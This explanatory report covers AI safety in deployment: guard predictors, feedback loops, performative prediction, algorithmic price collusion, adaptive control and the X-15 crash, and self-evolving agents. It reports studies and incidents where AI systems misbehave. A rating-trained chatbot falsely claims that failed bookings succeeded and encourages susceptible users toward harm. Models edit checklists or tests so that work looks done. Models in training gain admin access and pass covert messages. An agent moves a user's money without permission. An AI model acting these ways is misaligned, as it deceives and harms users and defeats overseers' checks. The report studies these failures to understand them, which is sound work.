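The household tasks justify the title better. Under the enforced guard, the share of these tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. It fell slightly for the other two models, and Qwen's drop, from 23.0% to 22.4%, looks like a single task out of 161. The guard also multiplied the amount of text that the models processed by 6.3 in digital work and by 3.2 in the household.

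Zhao and colleagues checked seven predictors against recorded runs and found part of the trouble: a predictor could be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky actions. This happens easily when risky actions are rare. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a predictor that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones. Predictions also tended to be worse for actions several steps ahead, where foresight would help most.

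The researchers tested whether agents used the content of the predictions by replacing it. In four versions, the guard's explanation was empty, irrelevant, garbled or padded with filler. In a fifth, they reversed the prediction, so that dangerous actions appeared safe and safe ones dangerous. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. With reversed predictions, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7.

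Zhao and colleagues conclude that the safety gains don't depend on faithful use of the predictions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the first four versions changed the explanation but kept the underlying judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guard could still block the right actions even if the agent was given a nonsensical reason. The reversed version did change the judgement. It still scored high on safety because most actions are safe, so a reversed guard blocks most actions, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. In this condition Gemini got a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7, so anyone comparing guards by safety alone would choose the reversed one.

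One of the household cases shows a more serious weakness. An agent wanted to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked this and advised it to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent then proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed the pour and the task failed its safety check. When its advice failed, this guard could only refuse and ask the same agent for another idea, whereas a Simplex monitor would have had a tested backup ready.

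The researchers also replaced prediction with a real trial. They copied the current state into a separate sandbox, ran the proposed action there and gave the guard the observed result. Gemini's safety score in digital work rose from 72.2 with predictions to 82.4 with trials, and its task completion improved slightly. For Qwen and GLM, trials worked about as well as predictions. Violations remained with all three models. The trial covers only one action and the rules that the sandbox can check, so an agent can pass it and still break a rule two steps later.

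Sandboxing also requires an environment that can be copied. A folder of files is easy to duplicate. With an email to a customer, the sandbox can show what the message contains, but it can't reproduce the customer's reaction.

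## When a process changes the data it learns from

Developers may train the next version of an email agent on customers' reactions to the emails it has sent. That would create a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs alter the data that later train or steer it. Google's cooling controller works in such a loop by design, since each setting it chooses changes the temperatures it will read five minutes later. Feedback loops cause problems when developers treat the data as if the system had not influenced them.

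### Shifts from outside and shifts a system causes

Distribution shift often has an outside cause. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a program that predicts car crashes, trained only on summer data and then used on snowy winter roads. They contrast this with *auto-induced distributional shift*, which the system's own behaviour causes. A program that warns drivers of imminent collisions reduces the number of crashes if it works, and so changes the records from which its developers would train a replacement. This shift is welcome, but it can mislead the developers. If they compare warnings with crashes, they will find that most warnings were not followed by a crash, and may conclude that the program gives false alarms.

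The shift can affect which inputs the system receives, $P(x)$, or how a given input relates to the outcome, $P(y|x)$. A news site that recommends inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which changes $P(x)$. A reader who has seen a false story tends to find it more believable afterwards and may click on similar ones, which changes $P(y|x)$. Reweighting the old data can at best correct for the lost readers, not for the changed interests of those who stay.

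Past human decisions can mislead a model in a similar way. In one set of medical records that Krueger and colleagues mention, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than other patients because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on a model's prediction from these records and treated such patients less aggressively, it would remove the reason for their low risk.

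To find out whether a system caused a shift, developers need to know what would have happened without it, which they can't learn from the running system's records. They can withhold the system from a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. This works less well when the two groups affect each other, as drivers on the same road do.

### Retraining on data that the last model produced

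The usual response to distribution shift is to retrain the model on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse what happens when the previous model helped produce those data. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

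They write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest expected loss $\ell$ on the data from the last model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Suppose a bank predicts how many days late a group of borrowers will pay, and charges them more the later it expects them to be. They would pay 10 days late on average if the bank predicted no delay, and each day of predicted delay adds $\varepsilon$ days to the actual delay. A prediction of $\theta$ therefore leads to an average delay of $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. If the bank minimises squared error, its best prediction for any batch of data is the average delay in that batch, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $10 + \varepsilon\theta$.

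| Retrainings so far | Prediction if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Prediction if $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 20, and the prediction settles there. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the bank underestimates the delay by 12 days, then 14.4, then 17.3, and the error keeps growing with each retraining. In practice something else would end this, such as the bank refusing to lend.

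Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. It needs a loss that curves upwards at least as strongly as a number $\gamma$ everywhere (*strong convexity*), and whose gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or the data (*joint smoothness*). It also needs a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the data can move, on average, for each unit of change in the parameters. Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

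$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

that factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single *performatively stable* model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. For squared error in the bank example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the limit is $\varepsilon < 1$.

Convergence can still be too slow to help. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the stable prediction is 100 days, and a bank that starts at 10 days needs 43 retrainings to get within one day of that. If it retrains monthly, that takes more than three and a half years.

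Retraining can also alternate between predictions without ever converging. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less, much as a forecast of heavy traffic might send every driver elsewhere. Each retraining fits the last outcome exactly, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the theorem with the same three assumptions and notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of them fails. The loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't cover most current systems, though retraining them may still converge.

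In a follow-up, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. Suppose an app predicts a delay of $\theta$ minutes on a road, drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, and the actual delay is $22 - 1.2\theta$ minutes. Retraining on the latest data alone gives predictions of 12, 7.6, 12.9, 6.5 and 14.1, with ever wider swings. If the app averages the delays from the last two rounds instead, it predicts 12, 7.6, 10.2, 11.3 and 9.1, and settles at 10. Averaging two rounds would not make the bank example with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ converge, though, because the bank's errors are all in the same direction.

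A model can be stable without being good. When the bank's prediction settles at 20 days, it is right on average, so the bank has no statistical reason to change it. But the bank's own charges now make borrowers pay twice as late as they would if the bank had predicted no delay. A check of the model's accuracy alone would not reveal this harm.

In the bank example, 20 is at least the prediction with the smallest error, provided that the spread of delays stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable prediction need not have the smallest error. Suppose that when a model predicts a probability of heads of $0.5 + \theta$, the true probability becomes $0.7 + 0.25\theta$. Retraining settles at a prediction of 76.7%, which is exactly right, with an average squared error of 0.179. If a model predicted 90%, the coin would land heads only 80% of the time, but the error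 would be lower, at 0.170, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the smallest error are close together when $\varepsilon$ is small, but a small prediction error does not necessarily mean a good outcome for the people in the data.

### Learners that gain by shifting their inputs

Ordinary retraining wouldn't find that exaggerated prediction, since each round only fits the data it has. Krueger and colleagues asked what would make a learner start using its influence on its data to raise its score. When a behaviour would raise the score, they call the incentive for it *hidden* if the learner doesn't learn the behaviour and *revealed* if it does. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal an incentive that nobody knew was there.

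Researchers tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages minus half a point per round, and one that always cooperates averages zero. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would mean it had learned to benefit from its effect on later rounds.

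Agents given ordinary training almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, many agents now cooperated. The reward had not changed, but an agent that had cooperated in the previous round began the next in a better position and scored higher, so selection tended to copy agents that cooperate. Ofria's digital organisms had evolved around his test through similar selection. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed even without a population, and in three of five runs its agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

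In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and drove some types of reader away faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so less accurate ones may not have been able to exploit the effect.

As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherited the benefits of its actions. This worked well in the small tests, although in one configuration agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news recommender, and the paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the other copies contained similar readers who were drifting in the same direction.

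These are toy experiments from 2020, and the researchers designed their recommender so that it could shift its readers. The experiments show that the training method can matter as much as the objective, but they don't measure how often real recommenders shift their readers. But a company that tries several versions on live users for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is also running a selection step. A version that has made its own users easier to predict will probably get the most clicks and be kept.

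More recent work has found feedback loops on a much shorter timescale. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) trains a language-model agent on the record of a task while the agent is still doing it, so each update affects the text used for the next. This helps while the agent keeps finding new information, but when it gets stuck, it repeats itself and the updates reinforce the repetition. The paper proposes giving repeated text less weight in training.

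### Training on what users like

A company can collect users' ratings of its chatbot's answers for almost nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on those ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest version of the model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved answers more likely.

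Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told the model they wanted to do something dangerous, such as take drugs again, and rated it well if it encouraged them.

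Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only a small share of susceptible users. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with the rest, because treating the two groups differently earns the highest average reward. Suppose susceptible users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for everyone then scores $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$ on average, and encouragement for everyone scores $-0.96$. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each group what it rewards scores 1, so a company that tracks average satisfaction would see the harmful model as a slight improvement.

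Standard tests would probably miss it as well. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, improved the benchmark scores but did not much reduce the harmful behaviour with simulated patients.

They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. This is harder for a filter or a user to recognise.

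The largest model Williams and colleagues trained, with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But none of the users were real, and the susceptible ones came with background notes suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. This made them easier to identify than they might be in life, though Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that description. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce selective manipulation, but provides little evidence about how many real users would reward it.

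A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem in public use with a flattering update to GPT-4o. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 because test results were good, despite some testers' doubts, and began to roll it back on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI says it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

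The A/B test was a weak check for this update because OpenAI judged the results partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were now part of the reward. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on the test for that reason alone. The testers' doubts were among the few signals that didn't depend on whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI gave them too little weight.

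OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that repeats the training without the ratings, so it is hard to say how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The model in the simulations singled out susceptible users, but OpenAI does not report that its model did. The loop also had little time to run, because OpenAI withdrew the model after a few days. Users' ratings of earlier versions had shaped it, but nobody found out what a model trained on ratings of the new version would have been like.

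### How the goblins spread

A company can also feed a model's own answers back into training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such loop, in which successive models came to mention goblins unusually often.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and the company looked for verbal tics. It found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The levels didn't seem alarming. With GPT-5.4 the following year, mentions of goblins were frequent enough that OpenAI investigated again, and it found them mostly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as other responses.

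OpenAI traced this habit to a reward for sounding nerdy. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that personality. OpenAI also used some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit, and it found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

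OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training and the habit had reached its data. The model launched without the personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex.

The growth figures don't show how common the word was. A 175% rise could take it from four answers in a million to eleven, or from four in a hundred to eleven. The evidence for the cause is also indirect, since OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without. Still, the unequal rewards and the examples in the later data fit the explanation well. The tic was harmless and easy to search for, but a tendency to overstate how well a task went could spread in the same way, and a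 search for odd words would not find it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a more worrying case. The report was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI's models in training exploited an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator access. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July, fixed the weaknesses and went on training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the system. Rogero argues that training during those months reinforced the models' habit of looking for exploits together. This is plausible if the exploits raised their scores, but Rogero takes the account from a conference talk and gives no measure of how much the training contributed.

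### Loops without any change of weights

OpenAI could in principle have stopped the goblins by ending all training. Other feedback loops occur even when a language model's weights never change, because the model reads its earlier attempts and the reactions to them before it tries again. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, therefore treats reward hacking during use and during training as separate problems.

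Alexander Pan and colleagues described such loops in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote a tweet to attract more engagement, with its earlier versions in view. The tweets became more engaging and also more toxic. In another example, an agent tries to pay a bill and gets an error because the account is short of money. The agent may respond by moving money from another of the user's accounts without permission. The error leads it to do this, although nobody has trained it to take money.

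In those cases, the harm is a side effect that the score doesn't measure. Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that the score itself can become unreliable. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of the model graded each draft and suggested improvements. Human readers marked the drafts by the same criteria. The model's grades rose and stayed high, but the readers' marks fell in the last round. A copy of the grader that saw only one draft at a time gave marks close to the readers', so the inflation came from the shared history of drafts and comments. When the writer and grader saw different amounts of that history, the gap between the grader's and readers' marks was no longer statistically significant.

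GPT-4 had the problem to a lesser degree, but *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite trend on a different task. Models were given a checklist of research work that was impossible to finish, so they could only get a high reward by editing the checklist to make the work look done. After each failure, the model saw its low reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but did so in 2% of the runs with reflection. By the $3/n$ bound, its rate on a single attempt was at most about 0.03%, and at that rate it would need nearly seventy independent attempts to reach 2%. Reflection therefore seems to have done more than provide extra tries. More capable models edited the checklist sooner and more often, in up to 97% of runs.

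The two findings are compatible. A better model is a better judge of an essay, so its grades drift less from the readers'. It is also better at working out what a low reward implies, and here the reward favoured cheating. The task was extreme because honest work could never succeed. These are all old models, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *COBALT* that even recent ones remain sensitive to misleading feedback. They gave models programming problems in which some tests were wrong. In one example, a model wrote a correct program, saw that it had failed a faulty test, and changed it to pass. The new program failed most of the correct hidden tests. Training the models on examples with faulty tests made them more likely to keep a correct program.

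An agent with a memory can carry such a mistake from one task to the next. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save each solution with a grade for later use. Tasks outside a benchmark usually have no answer key, so a language model, often the one that produced the solution, grades it and tends to overrate wrong solutions.

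Suppose a memory holds 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, and the chance of retrieving each one is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is its grade and $T$ controls how strongly grades matter. With $T = 0.5$ and accurate grades of 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, each right solution is 7.4 times as likely to be retrieved as each wrong one, and wrong solutions make up 3.3% of retrievals. If the agent gives every solution full marks, wrong solutions make up 20%. Many agents retrieve by similarity and ignore the grade at this stage. Overrating wrong solutions then doesn't make them come up more often, but the agent may still copy them with more confidence.

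This calculation compares two fixed memories and doesn't by itself show that the errors grow. In the researchers' test on database queries, an agent with a self-graded memory was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for an agent with no memory, so the inflated grades had not made the memory harmful overall. Their method for correcting the grades without an answer key raised the figure to 56.9%, which suggests that the inflation had prevented more than half of the possible gain.

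Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a second grader helps only if its errors differ from the first one's, and that a more capable model may have the same blind spots. Jane Pan and colleagues suspect a similar cause in the essay experiment. Running a program is a more independent check than asking another model about it, as long as the tests are right.

### Pricing algorithms that learn from each other

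When several learners share a market, each one's behaviour is part of the others' data. A pricing algorithm may learn that a high price earns well, when this is true only because its rival is also charging a high price that week. The rival's price, in turn, depends on what the rival has learned from the first algorithm. The standard proofs that such learners find the best policy don't apply here, because they assume an environment that doesn't change as the algorithms learn.

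Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) simulated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning algorithms sold competing products, and each repeatedly chose one of 15 prices after seeing the prices from the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. The economists measured the result as

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

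where $\pi$ is the average profit, $\pi_N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi_M$ the profit if the firms acted as one monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. The algorithms typically ended between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main example, $\Delta$ fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so more competitors helped but did not restore competition.

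To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. The brief price war made undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels discourage cheating. The economists concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude.

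Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated algorithms that trade stored electricity and argue that high profits can come from too little exploration rather than collusion. An algorithm may try a low price a few times while its rival is behaving erratically, get a poor result and never test that price properly again. Consumers pay too much either way, but the remedies differ. If the cause is poor exploration, regulators or designers might fix it by changing how the algorithms learn.

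The simulated algorithms also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which is too long for most real markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) removed much of that objection in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, where they had language models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models reached prices above the competitive level far more quickly, and small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices went.

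The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record lists the stations that bought it. The economists inferred which ones had from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

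In the version circulated in 2020, they estimated that adopting the software raised margins by about 9% at stations with local competitors, and found no increase at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would be about 2 cents. If the software only helped stations predict demand, those with no rivals should have gained too. This suggests that the software weakened competition.

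The cause is less certain. Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for example because they have new managers. To allow for this, the economists used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict adoption at each one. This rules out causes particular to a single station, but not a brand-wide change of strategy at the same time. They also can't see how the software sets prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise even without learned collusion, if one firm's software automatically responds to its rival's price changes and the rival knows that undercutting will gain it little. Simple fixed rules could do this, but margins in the two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which fits slow learning better than a fixed rule that works from the first day.

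## When the running system is no longer the tested one

If the pricing software at German petrol stations did learn to avoid price wars, it took about a year. An inspector who tested it in its first week would have correctly found ordinary competition. *Continual learning* is persistent change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience in deployment, and it makes test results go out of date even if the testers made no mistakes.

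### What changes, and for how long

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of continual learning by where the system stores what it has learned. Suppose a customer-service agent gives someone a refund and gets a warm thank-you.

- *Within a session*, the exchange stays in the context window, the text the model reads before each answer. The agent may offer the same customer more refunds, but the effect ends with the conversation.
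- *Through stored memory*, the agent writes a note that refunds earn good ratings and reads it before serving the next customer. Its weights stay the same.
- *Through weights*, training makes refunds more likely for every customer, and there is no note that anyone could find and delete.

Changes in a model's behaviour during a session don't persist after the session ends, so they are continual learning only in a loose sense. They can still do harm, since a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests over a long conversation.

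Pacchiardi and colleagues write $z_{s,t}$ for everything the system carries with it after turn $t$ of session $s$, including the conversation so far, its memories and its weights. Its answer to an input $x$ is a random draw from

$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x).$$

After each turn, an update rule computes the next state from the current state, the input, the answer and the feedback. In a frozen system the state stays at its starting value $z_{0,0}$, so the answers depend only on $x$. Testers sample $p(\cdot \mid z_{0,0}, x)$ before release. Even if they could try every possible $x$, they would know how the system behaves only in its starting state, and would have to guess how it behaves in later ones. Copies of the same release also reach different states with different users, and these states can end up far apart because each answer affects what the user types next.

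The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for changes to the weights, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from them, whereas someone can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves. That is a good reason to worry more about weights, but a memory can also change an agent a great deal, for better or worse, as it did with Tablan and colleagues' banking agent.

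### How a small risk per update adds up

Suppose each update has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a safety property, such as a model's refusal to write malware. The property then survives $n$ updates with probability $0.999^n$. If the developers test every update and catch nine in ten breakages, the risk per update falls to 1 in 10,000.

| Updates | Property intact, no testing | Property intact, tests catch 90% |
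|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |

A company that updates its model daily makes a thousand updates in under three years. If each customer's copy learns separately, the risk also grows with the number of copies. With 10,000 copies and a one-in-a-million risk per update, about ten copies will lose the property over those thousand updates, and the company won't know which ones.

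Real updates are probably not independent. A later update may repair what an earlier one broke, which would make the table too pessimistic. But updates may also push in the same direction. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from what its users accept and reject. Some users object when it refuses a request, saying they are security professionals and need the code for a test. Suppose 19 out of 20 of them are telling the truth. All 20 are pleased when CodeBot gives in and annoyed when it refuses, so it learns to give in, even to the one who means harm. CodeBot refuses a little less each month, although nobody has attacked the system and no single update looks like a breakage.

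In another of the post's scenarios, CodeBot learns about ways to break into software from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It may still refuse harmful requests as reliably as before, but the report on its capabilities is out of date. Testing more often helps with both problems, but a system that learns from all its interactions will also learn from the tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer.

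### Controllers that retune themselves

Control engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. An aircraft's control surfaces have far more effect in dense air than in thin air, so a setting that works near the ground may be useless at high altitude. An *adaptive controller* therefore changes its own settings in flight. The most important setting is usually the *gain*, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error.

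By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers would stay stable as long as the machine matched certain assumptions in the designer's model. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein then showed how fragile those proofs were, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). In their best-known example, the designer's model of the machine is

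$$\dot y = -y + 2u,$$

where $u$ is the control signal and $y$ is, in the simplest case, an error that the controller should bring to zero. With the feedback $u = -ky$, this becomes $\dot y = -(1+2k)\,y$. The error dies away for any positive gain $k$, and it does so faster when the gain is higher, so the designer has no reason to fear a high gain.

The real machine also has a lag of a fraction of a second, which the model leaves out. With the lag included, the behaviour of the loop depends on the roots of

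$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + (229 + 458k) = 0.$$

By a standard test, the loop is stable only if $31 \times 259 > 229 + 458k$, so $k$ must stay below about 17.

Now suppose the controller sets its own gain by a simpler rule than the ones Rohrs and colleagues studied, raising $k$ at a rate of $y^2$ per second. In the designer's model, the error vanishes and the gain stops rising. But a real sensor always has some noise. If the noise keeps the average of the measured $y^2$ at 0.01, the gain keeps rising by 0.01 every second. Starting from 5, it reaches 17 after twenty minutes. The controller works well for most of that time before the machine starts to shake, so it would pass a ten-minute test.

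Rohrs and colleagues found the same kind of slow drift in simulations of the standard algorithms when a small disturbance persisted. Engineers responded by designing controllers that ignore errors too small to tell from noise, put a hard upper limit on the gain, or steadily pull the gain back towards a value known to be safe. A limit of 15 would have prevented the instability here, but choosing that limit requires knowing about the lag, and the instability arose because nobody had included the lag in the model.

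The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flew with an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Honeywell designed the controller to raise its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly and rapidly, and then to hold the gain around that point. On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up during its 65th flight, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

According to Richard Hallion's history for NASA, *On the Frontier* (1984), an electrical disturbance during the climb had degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin upside down and diving at about 36 kilometres, with a good chance of recovery. But the MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation, which stopped it from reducing the pitch gain as the air got denser. The pitching grew more violent, and the aircraft broke apart at about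 20 kilometres under loads of more than 15 g.

The adaptive controller therefore did not start the emergency. The accident board blamed the original loss of control on distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. But in NASA's account, the controller's failure to adjust ended the chance of recovery. The 64 earlier flights couldn't have ruled this out. Even if we treat them as a fair sample, 64 flights without such a loss only put an upper bound of about 4.6% on the risk per flight, and none had included a recovery from a hypersonic spin.

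In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident flight with a later kind of adaptive controller, whose adjustments follow from a stability proof. The controller kept the simulated aircraft under control, which is encouraging, though it is only a simulation. Safety is harder to establish for language models than for either controller. An engineer can plot the MH-96's few gains on a chart, but no comparable theory identifies which values of a model's billions of weights are safe.

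### What happens to agents that improve themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improve themselves from experience. It examined separately the effects of changing the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which the agent calls the model). In each case the agent was trying only to get better at its work.

The researchers found the largest change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies that helped. They then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those notes. In a separate experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent built on a smaller model. The table gives refusals and successful attacks as percentages of harmful requests. The last column of each group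 shows the results when the researchers added a reminder to the prompt to treat memories only as references or to consider safety when combining answers.

| What changed | Refused: before | After | With reminder | Attack succeeded: before | After | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

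The improved workflow, which looked harmless, had the model generate three solutions separately, then combined them or picked the best. Shao and colleagues explain that this last step preferred detailed answers, which are the worse ones when the request is harmful. If the model refuses each attempt independently with a probability of 36.3%, it refuses all three only $0.363^3 = 4.8\%$ of the time, which is close to their result of 5.6%. The close match is partly luck, because refusals of the same request are surely not independent. Still, any procedure that tries several times and discards refusals will lower the refusal rate of a model that refuses inconsistently.

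The researchers also tested models that had updated their own weights by training on tasks they had invented, and every one became less safe. The tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful data would not have helped. Safety declined gradually in the two models that were tracked through 200 training steps. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its tendency to avoid phishing sites.

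Memory could change an agent much more suddenly. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60 and then became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that a few rounds earlier it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. This is a single run with a coarse test, but it shows how one event can affect an agent's behaviour more than fifty uneventful rounds.

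They also gave seven models records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which a convenient shortcut had earned good feedback. With those records, the models harmed the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and without any records they never did. A reminder reduced the figure to 51.4%. But the researchers had written the records by hand, so the result shows what a misleading memory can do but is little evidence of how often an agent would acquire one.

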